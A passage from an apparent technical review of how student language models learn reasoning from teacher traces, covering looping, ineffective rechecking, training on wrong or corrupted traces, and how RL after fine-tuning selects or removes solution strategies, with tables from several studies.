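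Suppose the teacher, at a hard point in a proof, takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time, and the student can't distinguish the right step from four others that look equally plausible. The student minimizes its loss by assigning 14% probability to each of the five steps and 30% to restating. Restating is now the most probable choice, so a student that always picks the most probable option keeps restating.

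Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in small models they trained to walk through a graph with five branches. When the models always took the most probable step, they reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random.

In the graph task, loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. The training walks chose branches at random, but the model learned slightly uneven probabilities and kept returning to the most probable branches. Training on walks that favoured unvisited branches removed these loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B also repeated itself on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It misapplied the test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times.

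Sampling at a higher temperature also removes most loops, but the students still wrote longer solutions than their teacher, so some of the underlying errors remained. *Ministral 3*'s remedy is to train on a teacher's full output probabilities, which may help because the student also learns how probable the alternative tokens were at each position.

### Checking that changes nothing

Student models can also copy the wording of a check without checking their work. *SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes this in models that take both images and text. After training on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the models produced expressions of hesitation and sudden insight, but often followed them with wrong or uninformative steps. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 55,000 traces that contained such expressions lowered its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.8 to 21.3.

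The imitated hesitation probably didn't cause most of that fall. Training on 25,000 traces chosen from a set without such hesitation lowered the score almost as much, to 21.6, and training on all 126,000 traces in that set lowered it to 12.7. Another weakness of the traces is that DeepSeek-R1 can't process images, so it worked from written captions. The models had also already been through instruction training, so the result may not apply to base models.

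*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often checking changes an answer in eight reasoning models, some distilled and some trained with RL, on five mathematics benchmarks. It identified every point at which a model reached a possible answer and examined the passage that followed. Over 90% of these passages kept the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

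These figures cover only the checking that follows a first answer. Checking earlier steps may help more, which would explain why Hu and colleagues' student model lost accuracy on AIME when they stopped it from writing words such as "wait".

Rechecks that don't change the answer can still make a trace more useful for training. Kang and colleagues cut correct traces after the first through sixth appearance of an answer and kept the total number of training tokens equal. Two student models scored on average 4.05 points higher when trained on the longest traces than when trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The traces probably offered few examples of correction, because the answers they rechecked were mostly right already.

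### Inherited errors and errors from the long format

A student inherits an error if its starting model already made it. LIMO may have inherited its failure to calculate the volume of a tetrahedron, since it failed even when Sun and colleagues asked for the volume separately. More rechecking is unlikely to help if the student doesn't know the right formula.

Other errors appear only after the student learns to write long solutions. Luo, Li and colleagues (*Through the Valley*, 2025) fine-tuned nine Instruct models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They tested the models on plain arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations, which requires no choice of strategy. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on this test dropped by 30%, while its average solution grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens. The model could solve many of these problems before training,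 so the new errors weren't left over from the original model.

Luo and colleagues blame the build-up of errors over longer solutions. This explanation fits the examples, in which models restated equations and repeatedly made similar mistakes. But training could also have made each calculation less reliable, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Training on more traces usually reversed the drop in accuracy. On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from 50% to 45% after 8,000 traces but reached 66% after 32,000. The smallest models didn't recover. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct started at 14% and scored 11% even after 220,000 traces. A student that does badly after a short training run may therefore still be learning the format, in which case its score is weak evidence of which methods it has learned.

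Looping also comes mainly from the long trace format. Pipis and colleagues found that the Instruct versions of several Qwen and Phi-4 models looped very little, while the reasoning versions looped often. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already looped somewhat, so training on long traces can worsen looping that a model already has.

### What the errors cost

Anyone who takes a single answer from the student is fully exposed to its remaining errors. In the two-method example, that answer is wrong 60% of the time, even though the student is four times as accurate as its base model.

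How much wrong solutions hurt majority voting depends on whether their answers agree. When 40% of attempts are right, the right answer almost always wins if the wrong answers scatter over many values. But if 45% of attempts give the same wrong answer, the right one wins only about a third of the time with 64 votes, and less often with more. An inherited misconception is more likely than random slips to produce such agreement.

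Voting excludes solutions that loop without reaching an answer. If the student gets 40% of attempts right and 60% of its failures are loops, then 36% of all attempts give no answer and 24% give a wrong one. With enough attempts, the right answer wins the vote even if all the wrong answers agree.

Wrong solutions are nearly harmless when a reliable checker can reject them. With such a checker, the student needs 2.5 attempts on average to find a correct solution, compared with about ten for its base model. Thorough tests for a program and formal verification of a proof are close to fully reliable, but most questions have no such checker.

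A less reliable checker works only if it wrongly accepts solutions much less often than the student produces correct ones. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, and a user takes the first answer it accepts. That answer is right 97% of the time if the student succeeds in 40% of attempts, but only 34% of the time if the student succeeds in 1%. A new method that rarely appears is therefore of little practical use without a very accurate checker.

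Faulty reasoning that passes a final-answer check can become more common as problems get longer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested a model trained on error-free solutions to generated school-style problems. The model's reasoning was invalid in 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. Users can ignore these errors unless they need the derivation, in which case they have to check every step.

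## What happens when the training traces themselves are wrong

Developers usually discard traces that end in a wrong answer, as DeepSeek did, so that the student imitates correct work. Some researchers have instead trained students only on the wrong traces. If students improve nearly as much from these as from correct traces, the gain is unlikely to come from learning particular correct solutions. It could still come from learning methods, because a trace can use a sound method and reach a wrong answer through an arithmetic error.

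### Correct and wrong traces from the same teacher

Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 competition problems. Of the 48,000 traces, 22,222 ended in the correct answer and 25,778 did not. They then trained separate copies of four models on each set. On five mathematics benchmarks, training on the wrong traces produced 94.7% of the gain in average accuracy that training on the correct ones did. The table compares the standard SFT scores for wrong traces, in percent, with those already given for correct traces.

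| Student | Accuracy before | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Pass@16 before | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 50.5 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 62.8 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 56.3 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 49.3 | 60.7 | 59.8 |

The pass@16 scores are more relevant to whether the students learned new strategies. Averaged over the four students, wrong traces produced 91% of the gain that correct traces did, so students can learn to solve a few more problems in 16 attempts mostly without seeing a correct answer.

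The students didn't simply memorise the solutions they were trained on. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the training problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, although every solution in its training data was wrong. The copy trained on correct solutions reached 36.4%. The results were similar with a teacher from another model family, with longer traces from Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, and with science questions as training problems. In each case, the students trained on wrong traces came within about two points on mathematics of those trained on correct traces.

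Wrong traces can also supplement a small set of correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces, and 26.4% after training on those plus five times as many wrong ones. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. Training on the larger set also took six times as many updates, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

Part of the improvement from fine-tuning may have little to do with reasoning. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B got better at logic puzzles after training directly on answers that were all wrong. A model can apparently learn something useful about the form of a task from incorrect examples.

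### What a wrong trace can still teach

In these experiments, traces are labelled wrong based only on their final answers. One of Yu and colleagues' wrong traces attempts the product of fractions described earlier, from 8/4 to 2008/2004. It correctly cancels neighbouring terms but numbers them from 2 instead of 1, so it ends with 503/2 instead of 502. A student could learn the cancellation from this trace about as well as from a correct one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces are nearly correct, and that the result may not hold for traces whose reasoning breaks down completely.

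A trace with the right answer can contain worse reasoning than one with a wrong answer. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. The trace with the wrong answer sensibly splits the problem into three cases: both mathematics courses, Algebra only, and Geometry only. Each case has 3 possibilities, for a total of 9, but the trace counts 6 in two of the cases and gets 15. The trace with the right answer counts the case with both mathematics courses three times under different descriptions. It finds 3 possibilities each time and reaches 9 by luck.

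Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with wrong answers and ten with correct answers from each of two teacher models. Of the 20 traces with wrong answers, 13 had only minor problems, while 6 of the 20 with correct answers had flawed reasoning. The sample is small, but it suggests that checking answers is a poor way to separate good reasoning from bad.

Some traces treated as wrong may be correct. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort 3,660 mathematics traces with wrong answers by type of error. It classified 2,599 as "evaluation system" errors and only 222 as logical or calculation errors. If "evaluation system" refers to faults in the marking, most of these traces may have contained sound mathematics.

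The students' scores also count only final answers, which could hide damage to their reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a model with its distilled version on 784 medical questions that both answered correctly. Excluding uncertain cases, 22.1% of the original model's reasoning steps were wrong, compared with 37.5% of the distilled model's.

Near-equal scores therefore aren't evidence that students fail to learn new methods, because most of the wrong traces probably contain usable methods. A more informative experiment would sort wrong traces by whether the method was valid, then train one student on invalid methods carried out carefully and another on valid methods with arithmetic errors.

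### Changing the content or the order of steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, deliberately damaged traces. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and on altered copies of those traces. In some copies they replaced digits with random ones or removed sentences containing words such as "wait". In others they used a language model to split the reasoning into steps, then deleted the steps, shuffled them or replaced them with steps from other problems. The changes to the steps left the written solution at the end of each trace intact. They also trained a student model on an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers.

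| Training traces | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| "Wait" sentences removed | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 50% of digits random | 36.7 | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced | 10.0 | 44.5 |

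(The paper gives the untrained model's average as 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that students learn from the structure of the traces and that the content of individual steps matters little. The small differences in the table are too noisy for ranking the changes to content. For example, removing only a fifth of the "wait" sentences gave a lower average (62.3%) than removing all of them. The gap between training on correct and wrong answers is 3.2 points, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those points.

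Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones is less damaging than it sounds. Each position still holds its original digit 37% of the time, because a random digit matches the original one time in ten. Any other particular digit appears only 7% of the time, so a student that usually picks its most probable token could still calculate correctly. When every digit is random, the correct digit is no more common than any other, which may be why accuracy collapsed. The student can apparently learn despite random, independent errors, but that doesn't mean it can do so when many traces share the same mistake.

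Shuffling or replacing steps had a much larger effect than moderate changes to the content. A student trained on shuffled traces began more than 92% of its solutions with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. It had learned the wording of a recheck but not when to do one. A student trained on only the final write-up, with all the steps deleted, scored lower than it had before training. Similarly, when Ren and colleagues cut the long reasoning from their traces, they lost nearly all of the gain on AIME.

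But reordering a trace's steps also changes its content. A step that refers to "the radius found above" is false if no radius has appeared yet, and a step from a combinatorics problem is irrelevant in a geometry solution. The experiment therefore doesn't separate structure from content as neatly as the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", suggests. It does show that correct final answers aren't enough, because models learned far less from shuffled traces, which still ended with correct write-ups, than from coherent traces with wrong answers.

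### Traces written by people

Chandra and colleagues compared correct and wrong traces with solutions written by people. The teacher, Gemma-2-27B-IT in most tests, generated many solutions to each training problem, and the researchers kept one correct and one wrong solution where both existed. They used MATH and GSM8K for mathematics, MBPP for short Python programs, and Countdown, which has no human solutions. The table shows each student's best accuracy in percent at any point in training.

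| Test | Student | Human traces | Wrong traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2 2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1 8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2 2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1 8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2 2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1 8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2 2B | – | 16 | 36 |
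| Countdown | Llama-3.1 8B | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 1.5B | – | 18 | 34 |

Students trained on the teacher's wrong traces did better than those trained on correct human solutions in every comparison here. Qwen2.5 1.5B gained little on MATH-500 or GSM8K from any of the sets, probably because it was already good at both. Chandra and colleagues say the wrong traces worked better because they were closer to what the student would write itself. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2 2B's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions, 0.58 on the wrong traces and 0.57 on the correct traces.

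To test the explanation, the researchers had the teacher reword the human solutions while keeping the same logical steps. This raised a 9B Gemma model's score on MATH-500 from 30% to 37%, above the 34% from training on the teacher's own correct traces. If the rewording kept the steps as instructed, the seven-point gain came from the presentation, not from new methods. It is less clear that familiarity was the cause, because the rewording made the text only slightly more predictable to the student (perplexity fell from 4.00 to 3.87). The teacher may also have spelled out steps that people had skipped.

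Correctness did matter when the same teacher wrote both sets of traces. Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma-2 2B on each MATH set five times with different random seeds. The model averaged 22.3% after training on correct traces and 18.3% after training on wrong ones, with scores varying by less than a point within each set. Before fine-tuning, it scored 17% with four worked examples in its prompt, so the wrong traces added very little.

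### Wrong traces come from harder problems

A teacher fails more often on hard problems, so they make up a larger share of the wrong traces than of the correct ones. A problem that the teacher solves 15 times in 16 adds 15 traces to the correct set and one to the wrong set. Training on hard problems could offset some of the harm from the errors.

In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 151,251 of DeepSeek-R1's programming solutions that passed their tests, and separately on the same number that failed. The model scored 52.3% on LiveCodeBench after training on the failed solutions and 47.0% after training on the successful ones. Looking for the reason, Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions were for harder problems. Training on all 445,618 solutions gave the best result, 54.1%.

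*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics. A student trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 43.3% for one trained on only the 421 correct traces. Filtering removed many of the long traces for difficult problems. It also more than halved the amount of data, so this comparison is weaker than the one in programming.

The differences between Chandra and colleagues' tests fit the same explanation. On GSM8K, they had wrong traces for only 594 problems, presumably the harder ones, and compared them with a random sample of correct traces. The wrong traces did slightly better. On MATH and MBPP, the two sets covered mostly the same problems, and the correct traces did better in four of the five comparisons.

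Yu and colleagues didn't balance their sets by problem either, so the 94.7% figure may overstate how well students tolerate errors. However, they found that difficulty made little difference to average accuracy for problems the student could already solve, which is evidence that the figure isn't inflated. Training on equal numbers of correct and wrong traces for each problem would settle whether it is.

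Difficulty may also contribute to the most surprising result for wrong traces. Tian and colleagues trained five models on equal numbers of correct or wrong mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B. Neither set consistently gave better results on mathematics. But on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the models trained on wrong traces scored about 12 points higher on average than those trained on correct ones. They argue that errors are more varied than correct solutions, which keeps the model from overfitting.

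At least some of that gap reflects harm from the correct traces. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, before fine-tuning. Its score fell to 42.0% after fine-tuning on the correct traces and to 62.1% after fine-tuning on the wrong ones.

### Wrong attempts that a teacher corrects

Wrong solutions are also useful in on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own solutions and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every point. In *ReNIO*, Lin, Chen and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, once on only solutions with correct answers and once on only those with wrong answers. Training on the wrong ones led to scores 3.6 points higher on AIME 2024 and 3.9 higher on AIME 2025. It also worked better when the teacher was a fixed copy of the student's original model.

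This looks like more evidence that errors are harmless, but the student isn't imitating them. In a common form of this training, the pressure on a token depends on

log(q / p),

where q is the student's probability for the token and p is the teacher's. If the student gives a mistaken token 60% and the teacher gives it 2%, the value is 3.4, and training lowers the token's probability. If the two agree, the value is zero. SFT on the same text would raise the mistaken token's probability.

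A wrong trajectory probably contains more points where the teacher disagrees with the student, so the student has more to learn from it. Lin and colleagues also found that training only on correct trajectories led to shorter solutions with fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe". Their result is about where correction is most useful, and it provides little evidence about what a student learns from copying a wrong trace.

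### When correctness matters

Correctness matters a lot when the errors run through the whole trace. Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for solutions in which every step was wrong. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons, and the task is to find how many lemons 4 gallons take. The answer is 3, but the trace multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4 and arrives at 9.26. The researchers then trained Gemma-2 2B on a mix of these traces and correct ones.

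| Share of fully flawed traces | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 100% | 8 |

The untrained model scored 12% with no examples in its prompt, so training only on flawed traces made it worse. The flawed traces were about as predictable to the student as the correct ones, with a starting loss of 0.59 against 0.57, so familiar wording didn't prevent bad reasoning from harming its performance. Even making only a quarter of the traces flawed lowered the score by five points, which suggests that invented formulas don't average out as random digits seem to.

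Whether the traces are correct also matters more when the answer depends on facts. Tian and colleagues repeated their experiment with traces for MMLU questions, where logical errors were the most common kind. All four Qwen students averaged higher on the general tests after training on correct traces than on wrong ones, by 2.3 to 5.0 points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the advantage ranged from 4 to 10 points. Llama, however, averaged slightly higher after training on the wrong traces.

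The gap between training on correct and wrong traces was largest on Countdown, where the students started with the least ability. All three scored zero without examples and between 6% and 16% with four examples in the prompt. Training on wrong traces raised their scores to between 16% and 21%, while training on correct traces raised them to between 34% and 38%. Measured from the four-example scores, wrong traces produced only about a quarter to a third of the gain that correct traces did.

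An algebra trace with a slip in it may still show the whole method, but a wrong Countdown trace never shows a successful search. For example, to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, a correct trace finds 86 − 50 = 36, adds 63 and subtracts 42. The wrong trace for the same puzzle contains a few attempted combinations and ends with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31.

The near-equal scores in competition mathematics may therefore not carry over to students that lack a method. Those students had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining and could probably recognise a sound approach in a trace despite a small error. A student that is new to a task has less prior knowledge to use, and on Countdown such students learned much more from traces that worked.

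## What reinforcement learning adds after fine-tuning

A student model trained only to copy traces gets no feedback on which of its own solutions are wrong. RL provides that feedback because the student generates its own solutions and a program grades them. Researchers disagree about what role this leaves for SFT. On the selection account, the student learns its solution strategies from SFT, and RL selects the ones that work. On the form account, SFT only needs to teach the form of a solution, and the student finds the reasoning through RL.

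### A GRPO update step by step

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which favours solutions that score above their group's average. In the simple version that Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, the model first samples 8 or 16 solutions to a problem and a program scores them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If Sᵢ is the reward of solution i, the result, called its advantage, is

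Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − mean(S)) / std(S).

Finally, the optimiser raises the probability of every token in the solution if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size.

With one right solution in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right solution gets an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38. With seven right solutions, the one wrong solution gets −2.65 and each right one gets 0.38. The largest advantages, positive or negative, therefore go to rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones.

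A group without a single success gives no signal, and how often that happens depends on the model's success rate.

| Success rate on the problem | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 16 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% |

SFT can make a problem learnable by raising the model's success rate on it, which moves the problem down this table. If the rate rises from 1% to 20%, about eleven times as many groups of eight contain a success. SFT can raise the rate by making a known method more common or by teaching the model to finish its solutions, without teaching a new method.

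Very easy problems are just as useless to GRPO. At a success rate of 95%, two-thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no failure. During training, Liu and colleagues therefore remove problems that the model solves in every attempt.

### How rare correct solutions disappear

GRPO lowers the probability of mistakes that the student actually makes, which SFT can't do. But it can also make a correct method rarer.

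Suppose 30% of a model's attempts at a problem succeed by method A, 0.5% succeed by method B and 69.5% fail. About 96% of groups of eight attempts contain no solution by method B. Training on a typical group raises the model's score for A, lowers its score for wrong solutions and leaves its score for B unchanged. The table treats each kind of solution as a single option and shows how the probabilities, in percent, change as these updates add up.

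| Change in scores | Right by A | Right by B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 0.50 | 69.5 |
| A up 1, wrong down 1 | 75.8 | 0.46 | 23.8 |
| A up 2, wrong down 2 | 95.7 | 0.22 | 4.1 |
| A up 3, wrong down 3 | 99.3 | 0.08 | 0.6 |

At first, B's probability rises slightly as wrong solutions become less likely. Once A is more common than the wrong solutions, B's probability falls, because the three probabilities must add up to one. By the last row, the chance that B appears at least once in 256 attempts has fallen from 72% to 19%. The occasional group that contains B hardly changes this, because A gets the same kind of reward sixty times as often.

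Coverage doesn't fall on this problem, because method A solves it. It can fall on another problem that only method B solves, if the model has learned to prefer A in general. The RL model that stopped working backwards in Zhou and Li's cookie problem had lost a method this way.

GRPO also discourages good methods that the model carries out badly. Every token in a failed attempt loses probability, including those in a sound opening. If method B succeeds 10% of the time and the group's average success rate is 40%, B's attempts have a negative advantage on average. Training then makes B rarer before the model learns to use it well.

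RL is more likely to reinforce a rare method if it works more often than the common one. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes a theoretical analysis in which RL first raises the probability of tokens that already earn rewards, while the probability of a rare but better token stays flat. The model samples the better token often enough to reinforce it only after long exploration, when the common tokens have little left to gain. In the example above, A and B earn the same reward when they are right, so nothing would ever make B more likely again.

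### Selecting between two known strategies

Matsutani and colleagues found that RL after SFT mainly removed incorrect clusters of solutions, which fits the selection account. *Select and Improve* tests that account more directly because its traces contain known strategies.

Its problems use arithmetic on only the numbers 0 to 10, and results wrap around, so 10 + 2 = 1. Each problem also renames the numbers at random, which makes the ordinary arithmetic a model has memorised less useful. In evaluation problems, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and has to find the result. In inversion problems, it gets the operations and the result and has to find the starting number. For example, if adding 3 to x and then adding 1 gives 3, what is x?

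A solver who works backwards undoes the steps, computing 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = −1, which wraps around to 10. One who works forwards writes the equation x + 3 + 1 = 3 and solves it. Each strategy can handle both types of problem, but working forwards is much easier for evaluations and working backwards for inversions.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with two to five operations. Each copy's traces worked only forwards, only backwards, or in either direction at random. The researchers then trained the copies with GRPO on problems with six to nine operations. The accuracies below are percentages on new problems with six to nine operations.

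| Traces | Problem type | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Mixed | Evaluation | 64.3 | 97.1 |
| Mixed | Inversion | 27.1 | 94.1 |

RL never made up for a strategy that was missing from the traces. Students trained on one strategy stayed at about 11% on problems that suited the other, close to the 9% expected from guessing among eleven answers.

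Those students received rewards regularly, since at a success rate of 10.7%, 60% of groups of eight attempts contain a right answer. RL can use a success only if the model can repeat what led to it, but most of these answers were probably lucky guesses, so GRPO was reinforcing solutions with no method that could work again.

The mixed student learned within about 40 RL steps to work forwards on evaluations and backwards on inversions. The paper calls this selection the largest source of improvement, but its figures suggest that selection accounts for slightly less than half of the gain. A student that always chose the better strategy, and carried it out as well as the single-strategy students did after SFT, would score about 70% overall. The mixed student rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, so the remaining gain of about 26 points came from carrying out the strategies more reliably, especially the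 backward one. That part of the gain required training on harder problems. When RL used only problems with two to five operations, the mixed student reached 60.0%.

The experiment shows that RL can depend completely on the strategies in the traces. It covers one artificial task, a small model and at most 1,000 steps of RL, so it can't show that RL never finds a strategy that isn't in the traces.

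### Problems solved for the first time after RL

Liu and colleagues studied the same sequence of training on real problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base of DeepSeek's 7B student, on DeepSeek-R1's traces, using datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. They then used RL to train on mathematics, then code, then mathematics again. RL raised their best SFT model's accuracy from 62.0% to 72.6% on AIME 2024, from 48.4% to 64.8% on AIME 2025, and from 43.8% to 52.1% on a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems.

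Models that were better after SFT were still better after RL, but by less. On AIME 2024, the gap between two of them shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6. RL could therefore supply much of what the weaker model lacked relative to the stronger one, most likely reliability. On AIME 2025, however, a substantial gap remained between the best SFT model and DeepSeek's student after both had RL training on mathematics.

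The results with many attempts per problem are mixed. The RL model's lead over its SFT starting point on AIME 2025 fell from 8.3 points at 8 attempts to 1.2 at 128, as the selection account predicts. On the recent programming problems, the lead was still about 5 points at 128 attempts. The RL model solved more than ten additional problems in each of two programming sets, including problems that the SFT model had failed 128 times.

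Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to lucky guesses on AIME, which are much less of a problem in programming. But 128 failures show only that the SFT model's success rate is below 2.3%, with 95% confidence, so RL may have amplified solutions that the model already produced occasionally. In an earlier version of the project, some programming problems became solvable after RL although DeepSeek's 7B student had failed them as many as 1,024 times. With 1,024 failures, the upper bound is near 0.3%, which makes amplification a less complete explanation but doesn't rule it out.

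Selection also can't easily explain an improvement in a different subject. After Liu and colleagues ran two stages of RL on mathematics alone, the model's score on a set of programming problems rose from 48.8% to 52.1%. RL must therefore have improved something that mathematics and code share, such as the ability to sustain a long derivation.

How much a model explores during RL also affects its accuracy. After the second stage, the model scored 64.6% on AIME 2024 with a sampling temperature of 0.6 in RL, 67.6% with 0.85, and 65.3% with 1.0. At a low temperature, the model seldom samples rare solutions, so RL has few chances to reinforce them, while a high temperature produces more failures.

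The main challenge to the selection account comes from *ProRL* (2025), which concludes that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. *Select and Improve* found no new strategies in its own experiments, but it accepts that new abilities seem to emerge when RL continues on hard problems. This is compatible with how GRPO works. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, about one in 125 groups of eight attempts will contain a success, and progress on related problems can raise that rate until successes become common. A new strategy could then develop through small changes, each of which the model could already produce when RL reinforced it.

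### Restoring accuracy after corrupted traces

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) argue for the form account in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They trained OLMo-2-1B, a base model with a billion parameters, on GSM8K traces containing errors that a program had inserted. The program used six kinds of error, including wrong calculations, invented numbers and missing steps. It put the error in the first or last calculation and carried the consequences through to the end.

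In some versions, the researchers then restored the correct final answer. In others, they kept the reasoning correct and changed only the answer. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the traces. Including one clean set for comparison, they made 361 versions of the training data and applied SFT and then GRPO to each. GRPO always used the original problems with their correct answers.

They also made "form-only" traces, which contain almost no reasoning. In one, the problem is 655 + 115, and the solution follows the usual layout but gives 26 as both the sum and the final answer. The scores are pass@2 percentages on GSM8K.

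| Training before RL | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.00 |
| Clean GSM8K traces | 43.61 | 60.71 |
| GSM8K traces, all corrupted (average) | 13.80 | about 60 |
| 8 form-only traces with right sums | – | 60.93 |
| 8 form-only traces with wrong sums | – | 69.30 |

The "about 60%" figure is the accuracy after RL, not the share of lost accuracy that RL recovered. RL recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, and even the worst corrupted version finished only 1.83 points below the clean one.

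The fall in accuracy before RL overstates how much reasoning ability the students lost. Accuracy dropped most when the traces had correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. A student trained on those traces could solve a problem correctly and then write down a different answer. RL could correct this by changing the last line.

Misra and colleagues also report almost no correlation between accuracy before and after RL. But the 361 versions had such similar accuracy after RL that there was little variation to predict. This is good evidence that errors in the traces did no lasting harm here, but much weaker evidence that a student's accuracy before RL never matters.

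Eight wrong sums are also unlikely to teach better reasoning than eight right ones. The eight-point gap between them probably reflects how well such a short training run happened to fix the model's formatting. Formatting mattered a lot because the scoring program accepted only answers in an exact format, and the model trained without SFT formatted its solutions badly.

Several features of the experiment favour the form account. GSM8K needs only basic arithmetic, and the model already had a pass@1 of 22% at the start. If it had that success rate on every problem, 86% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. RL therefore had plenty of correct reasoning to reinforce. SFT's advantage also shrank with more attempts. At 32 attempts, RL without SFT reached 80.1%, and other versions were less than 10 points better. SFT mostly helped RL make the model reliable on problems it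 could solve anyway.

### Habits that RL can build on

A correct layout isn't always enough. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with RL on the number puzzle Countdown. They used PPO, a related algorithm that usually compares each attempt's reward with a learned estimate of the reward instead of a group's mean. Both models started with similar, low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

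Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failed attempts, which Llama rarely did. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these behaviors, as well as setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. When they applied RL again, Llama improved about as much as Qwen.

Llama did equally well when all of the traces ended in wrong solutions, but training on traces with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at about 30% to 35%. Misra and colleagues' form-only traces worked on GSM8K because the model could already do the reasoning the problems needed. In Countdown, a model has to try combinations, notice failures and go back, so the traces had to include those steps.

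Wrong traces lack successful searches, but RL can supply them from the student model's own attempts. The absence of RL may explain why Chandra and colleagues' student models learned so much less from wrong Countdown traces than from correct ones. The two studies used different teachers and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

When Llama had learned all four habits from the traces, RL strengthened checking and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and working backwards. Each of the two reduced habits survived RL when the traces paired it with backtracking alone. Whether a habit survived therefore depended partly on which others the model could use instead.

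### Combining skills that a model learned separately

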